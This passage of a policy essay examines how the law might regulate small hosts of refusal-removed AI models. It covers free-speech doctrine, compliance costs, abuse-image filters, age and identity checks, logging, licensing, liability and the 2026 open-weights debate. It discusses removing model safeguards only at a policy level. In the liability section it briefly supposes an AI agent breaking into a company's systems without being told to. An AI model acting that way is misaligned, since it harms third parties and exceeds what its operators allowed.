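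*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues against treating weights as speech because, unlike source code, they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that courts have upheld restrictions even on source code when they targeted what the code did. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), for example, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

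Another article in Lawfare takes the opposite view. It argues that language models are models of "pure speech" because of what they are made from, and so deserve the protection of strict scrutiny, though it admits that this is contestable. The functional argument seems stronger when applied to an uploader, since nobody learns much by reading a modified model's weights. But a law that banned certain weights because the model will discuss forbidden subjects would look like a content restriction, whatever courts decide about weights in general.

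Courts also haven't settled whether AI outputs are protected speech. In *Garcia*, the suit over a teenager's death, the judge declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues that AI output isn't protected speech because it has no protected speaker behind it. He adds that rules on it can still burden people's ability to listen or express themselves. Courts would review such rules less strictly than direct restrictions on speech. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, expects most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for children, to fail strict scrutiny.

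The dispute over whether a model's output is speech matters less for small hosts because their users have speech rights of their own. A novelist who uses an uncensored model to write a violent scene is exercising those rights, even if the output itself is not protected. A law that barred hosted models from answering questions about explosives would therefore face a serious challenge under either theory, but a law that required a password for access would not.

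### What compliance would cost

Few published prices relate to AI hosts, but prices for similar services give a rough idea of the costs. Suppose that each month the free public site gets 1,000 new visitors and answers 30,000 text requests, and that each request and its reply together take up 5 kilobytes.

| Duty | Published price | Annual cost to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Free software can add one | Nothing |
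| Contact point | $6 to register a copyright contact with the US Copyright Office for three years | $2, plus the time spent on complaints |
| Storing text logs | About 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month from Amazon | Under $1 |
| Age checks | 40 cents each, according to court papers in a Texas case | $4,800 |
| Identity checks | $1.50 each from the payment company Stripe | $18,000 |
| Image filter | Free classifiers exist | Extra computing |
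| Insurance | No published price for this risk | Unknown |

These are list prices, and a large customer would pay less, but the cost of checking each visitor would still close most unpaid sites. The paid service can afford the checks much more easily, since a single identity check costs less than 1 per cent of the first year's revenue from a subscriber who pays $20 a month.

### Logins and complaints

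Requiring a login is the easiest duty to justify for open home servers. An outsider can detect a violation, as SentinelLABS did when it scanned for open servers, and the owner can comply in minutes. The owner loses no lawful use of the server, because they never meant to serve strangers. Some of those strangers would find another open server or run a model themselves, but others would lose free computing that they had no right to use. Someone who chooses to serve the public should instead have the duties of a public site.

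The closest existing laws apply to manufacturers. Since April 2024 the UK has banned universal default passwords on internet-connected consumer devices. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many software products to have secure default settings from December 2027, although it exempts non-commercial open-source software. The same approach would suit the packaged programs people use to run models. If the maker changed the default settings, every new installation would block access by strangers, and regulators would not have to find the owners.

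Existing servers need a different method. When a scan finds an open server, a regulator can give its network address to the internet provider, which can forward a warning to the subscriber without telling the regulator the subscriber's name. Japan has run a scheme of this kind for insecure household devices since 2019. An owner who ignored several warnings could face a modest penalty, and the regulator would need the owner's identity only at that point. Speech and privacy objections are weak if the scan checks only whether the server is open and doesn't read what people ask it.

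The equivalent basic duty for the free public site and the paid service is to publish a contact address and respond to complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires this of hosting services, but a chatbot that stores nothing for users probably isn't covered. A new rule could cover any service that lets the public use a model. An investigator could check for an address in seconds and send a test complaint. An email address would be enough, so hobbyists wouldn't have to publish where they live.

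Specifying what a host must do after a complaint is harder. A host can delete an image from a gallery but not a false accusation from a model's weights. The rule would need to list other measures the host can take, such as blocking answers about a named person, banning an abusive account or adding a filter. It would also need to protect hosts from malicious complaints, because unpaid operators who face liability for ignoring a complaint have good reason to remove lawful material without looking closely.

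A duty to list a contact address would also make it harder for a host to benefit from not knowing about harm, because an earlier victim's complaint would show that the host had been warned and so strengthen a claim like the retired teacher's. But the duty would not help the site's first victim.

### Blocking abuse images

The argument from harm is strongest for a duty to block sexual images of children and non-consensual sexual images of real adults. Making such an image is itself harmful to any real person it shows, and very few lawful uses of a model require making one. The EU ban on nudification systems and the UK offence of supplying tools that generate intimate images already come close to such a duty.

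A tester can upload a photograph of a consenting adult to a site and see whether it accepts a request to undress them. Police or specially authorised testers would have to run any tests involving children, because the test itself could be a crime. The host has the same difficulty testing its own filter, but it can combine two checks that it can test lawfully, one for nudity and one for whether a person looks young, and block any image that triggers both.

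Filters that compare images with databases of known abuse material would not recognize the new images that a generator makes. A classifier that checks each picture before the user sees it takes extra computing, but usually much less than generating the picture did. Refusing uploads of people's photographs takes even less. Some users would switch to running an image model at home, where no filter applies. But many people use nudification sites because they are easy, and installing a model takes more effort and a suitable computer.

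Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology shows how poor drafting can put such a duty at risk. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Techdirt, which covers free-speech law, condemned the apps but called the statute overbroad. A narrower law would cover only realistic images of identifiable people made without their consent, and would accept reasonable precautions as a defence.

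American law also treats some images of imaginary children differently from images of real ones. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on material that only appeared to show children. A US duty would therefore be safest if it relied on obscenity law and on the rights of real, identifiable children. Hosts could still choose to block more.

The duty would apply to the free public site, and also to the paid service if it offers images. It is poorly suited to someone who uploads a model, because people who download it can switch off a filter.

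### Age checks, logs and identity checks

American states can require age checks for online pornography. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law covering websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. That threshold makes sense for a site with a fixed catalogue, which an image generator doesn't have. A law covering generators would need to be based on what they can produce or what people actually make with them, as the UK's rules are.

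Anyone can see whether a site checks ages, which explains why Ofcom has enforced this duty more readily than most. The duty's effect on harm is less clear. Lang and colleagues (2025) compared Google searches in American states with and without age-check laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by about half. Searches are only a proxy for visits, but the pattern suggests that many users switched to sites without age checks. An unpaid host would probably block the state or country rather than pay for checks.

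Age checks don't address fraud or malware, and they create a privacy risk. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity documents from a supplier. A hobbyist shouldn't hold such documents. If the law requires age checks, the host should receive only a yes or no from a separate service.

Logs cost little to keep and could help a victim prove which model wrote a message. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* includes logging among the mechanisms that connect model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but most uncensored chatbots aren't high-risk.

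A general duty to keep logs fails two of the tests. Nobody can see from outside whether a host keeps logs, so a regulator would usually discover a breach only after harm had occurred and the evidence was gone. Privacy is a bigger obstacle in the EU. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications, showing who contacted whom and when. A log of prompts would go further by recording what people wrote, including medical questions and sexual fantasies.

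A duty to preserve evidence on request is easier to defend. US federal law already lets investigators require certain providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the request. A similar rule could let victims' lawyers require a host to keep everything related to a specific complaint. It wouldn't help against a host that records nothing, but it would bar other hosts from deleting evidence after receiving a request.

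Identity checks have the strongest justification for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks. The closest parallel is a 2026 release by OpenAI. The Center for American Progress reports that, at the US government's request, the company first released the model only to trusted partners it had told the government about. A law could require hosts to verify customers' identities before giving them access to any model on an official list, or to an altered copy of one. A sole trader can't reliably measure a model's hacking ability, so a government institute would have to maintain the list.

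An investigator could test compliance by trying to open an account under a false name. The rule would cover the paid service if it sold a listed model. A company such as Abliteration, which had no robust identity checks in September 2026, would have to add them. The rule would affect the open home server much less, since few people can run the most capable models at home. If smaller models gained the same abilities, the rule would lose much of its value, because users could avoid it by downloading one.

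Anonymity has some constitutional protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing for foreign communist literature. A host could argue that identity checks similarly deter people from obtaining lawful information. The government would have a stronger defense if the rule covered only tools that can attack computer systems, and not every model that discusses hacking.

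### Registration and licensing

China requires many public AI services to file with the authorities before they launch. The United States has no comparable requirement for small hosts, and the main American bills would regulate developers of the most capable models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three of these bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would rely more on outside verification. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

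A 2025 Senate proposal would have gone further on open weights. Biometric Update reports that it would have banned deploying a covered model, including releasing it as open source, unless its developer complied with a federal evaluation programme. But the proposal's computing threshold would have excluded the models that most hobbyists run.

Extending registration to everyone who hosts a model would be a mistake. The authorities could detect an unregistered public site, but they couldn't follow up most breaches because so many people alter and run models. LexisNexis' *How the EU’s rules on AI models will ripple down* predicts that the EU's AI Office won't have the capacity to monitor everyone who fine-tunes models, and will focus on the largest providers. A register would also give the government a list of private individuals who run controversial models, and would omit the hosts most likely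 to help criminals.

Licensing raises a separate problem in the United States, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak. Vagle's October 2026 proposal in Lawfare calls for First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme for weights.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case on film censorship, shows what such protections involve. A state board had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly or go to court, to prove that the film was unprotected, and to accept a prompt ruling from a judge. Applied to weights, these rules would stop a regulator from delaying a release indefinitely or refusing it on vague grounds. They would also be expensive for the government to follow if thousands of modifiers applied, which is a good reason to require a licence only for a few very capable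 models and not for uploaders of ordinary ones.

### Strict liability with compulsory insurance

The case for strict liability is about incentives as well as compensation. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argues that liability shapes how producers and users behave. Under negligence law, a company may avoid testing its model because the results could later show that it knew about a danger. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that no-fault liability removes this reason to stay ignorant, because the host pays whether or not it knew.

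The post proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they had acted themselves. This includes private individuals who run an open-weight model at home or in the cloud. The proposal also covers criminal law, which drew the strongest objections. One commenter accepted that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills of someone the dog bites, but not that the law should treat the owner as if they had bitten the person. The post's author agreed that individuals should be treated more leniently.

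Strict liability would also raise free-speech problems. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law didn't require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only what they had read. If courts treat a model's words as speech, no-fault criminal liability for them could similarly lead hosts to allow only output they had checked. Liability for harm a model causes through its actions, such as breaking into a computer, carries less constitutional risk.

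The SAFE AI Act makes roughly this distinction. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. That could cover an agent that breaks into a company's systems without being told to. The Act wouldn't help the retired teacher, because the model gave the fraudster the script he asked for, and the site's owner isn't the developer.

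Liability alone achieves little against people without money, so its supporters often turn to insurance. Compulsory car insurance works because the police can check a number plate, millions of drivers share the cost, and insurers have decades of accident records. Hosts have no equivalent of a number plate, and nobody knows how many there are or how often their models cause harm. There could also be far too few hosts to share the cost. If 1,000 hosts bought insurance and one of them caused a $10 million loss, each would have to contribute $10,000 to cover that loss alone.

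Insurers have been moving away from covering this risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. If a law required cover that nobody sold, it would in effect ban small hosts. The owner of the free public site would close it or run it in secret, and some operators would set up a company with no assets to take on any claims, as commenters on the LessWrong post predicted.

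Compulsory insurance is more plausible for a business that sells access to a highly capable model. The insurer could require identity checks and filters before offering cover, and the business could pass the premium on to customers. Payment companies already check who their merchants are, and they could refuse to serve a business without a policy.

### The dispute over open weights

The largest public argument about open-weight models in 2026 was about whether developers should be free to publish them. It matters to hosts because it affects which models they can get and how much restriction governments will accept.

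On 24 July, after reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by early August, including OpenAI. The letter argues that open weights reduce costs, let organisations keep control of their data and prevent a few companies from dominating AI. It concedes that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that more people can find and fix flaws in an open model.

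Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that the company had never advocated a ban. In the post, Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese ones, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It wants to require safety testing before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. Amodei doubts that openness always favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

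The best argument for tighter control is that a single misuse might kill a very large number of people, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. If that is true, duties on hosts come too late, and they also miss everyone who runs the model privately. The government would have to test models before release, and anyone serving the most dangerous ones to the public would need to know who their customers were.

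Some critics thought Anthropic wanted too much regulation. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good, and warns that American restrictions would leave developers everywhere building on foreign tools. Safety advocates thought Anthropic asked for too little. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a bill the company had circulated privately in Congress could make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the backlash.

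Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from every new model that needs its chips, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no open ones.

The best argument against restriction is that only people who follow the rules would lose the tools. The Next Web observes that Anthropic itself made this argument in June 2026, when a government order forced it to withdraw two models. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that open models matter for analysing sensitive data and for authorised security testing. A lawyer or hospital may want to run a model on its own machines so that no outside company sees the data. Restriction would also reduce competition. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's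 Open AI Models* (2026) explains that rival hosts can offer the same open model, which pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Fixed compliance costs would drive out the smallest hosts first.

This argument is a strong objection to licensing everyone but a weak one to the lighter duties. Requiring a password on a home server takes nothing away from researchers, and a filter for sexual images of real people doesn't hinder security testing. Amodei's point about legitimate businesses also doesn't settle what the paid service should have to do. The service may be a lawful American company, but it sells access to strangers, and some of them may be the bad actors in question.

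Mandatory testing should include a version of the model with its refusals removed, since hosts can obtain one soon after release. To combine openness with testing, the Manhattan Institute suggests that AI companies that want antitrust protection so they can cooperate on security should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

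Lawmakers were still debating the issue in December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, pressed them to keep open weights available (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Small hosts have hardly featured in the debate, and Congress may leave them to the states. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Dean Ball's draft federal statute puts more emphasis on avoiding a patchwork of state rules. It would set national rules for developers but still let states regulate how people use and deploy AI.

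### What should trigger a duty?

A legislature also has to decide what triggers each duty. Triggers based on size, payment, knowledge or type of output lead to very different results for the four example operators.

| Trigger | Open home server | Free public site | Paid service | Uploader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, such as revenue or computing used in training | Not covered | Not covered | Usually not covered | Not covered |
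| Payment | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Usually not covered |
| Knowledge of misuse | Covered after a warning | Covered after a complaint | Covered after a complaint | Covered, but can only remove its own copy |
| Type of output | Covered if strangers can make prohibited images | Covered for images | Covered if it offers images | Covered only if the law includes image models as files |

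A host's size is a poor basis for deciding whether hosting rules apply to it, because a site with no revenue can make the same sexual image as a large company. Size is a sensible test in rules about catastrophic risk from new models, since training the most capable ones takes a great deal of money.

Payment works well as a trigger for duties on the paid service. It leaves records that identify the operator, provides income to cover identity checks and gives the authorities a way to apply pressure. But if payment were the only trigger, the free public site could offer the same service with no duties, and some paid services would switch to donations or advertising. The law should therefore count donations and advertising as payment too.

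The fairest rule for hobbyists is that their duty to act begins when they learn of a problem. The owner of an open home server who has never heard of a problem has done little wrong, but one who ignores three warnings from an internet provider has chosen not to act. On its own, this rule rewards hosts who avoid finding out, so it works only if they also have to accept complaints.

For a free public site, the type of output is the best trigger for a legal duty. A prohibited image causes much the same injury whether or not the host charged for it, and the host can add a filter before anyone complains. This trigger works less well for text, because a phishing email may look just like a bank's real message and a security researcher may have good reason to ask for attack code. For text, a legislature would do better to rely on complaints and to require identity checks only for models with exceptional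 hacking ability.

None of the four triggers works well for someone who uploads a text model, because the uploader usually takes no payment, sees no output and can delete only one copy. A legislature could still require a label saying that the refusals have been removed, which would cost nothing and help hosts understand what they are running. The label would also make the model easier for criminals to find, although many uploaders already advertise the missing refusals in the model's name.
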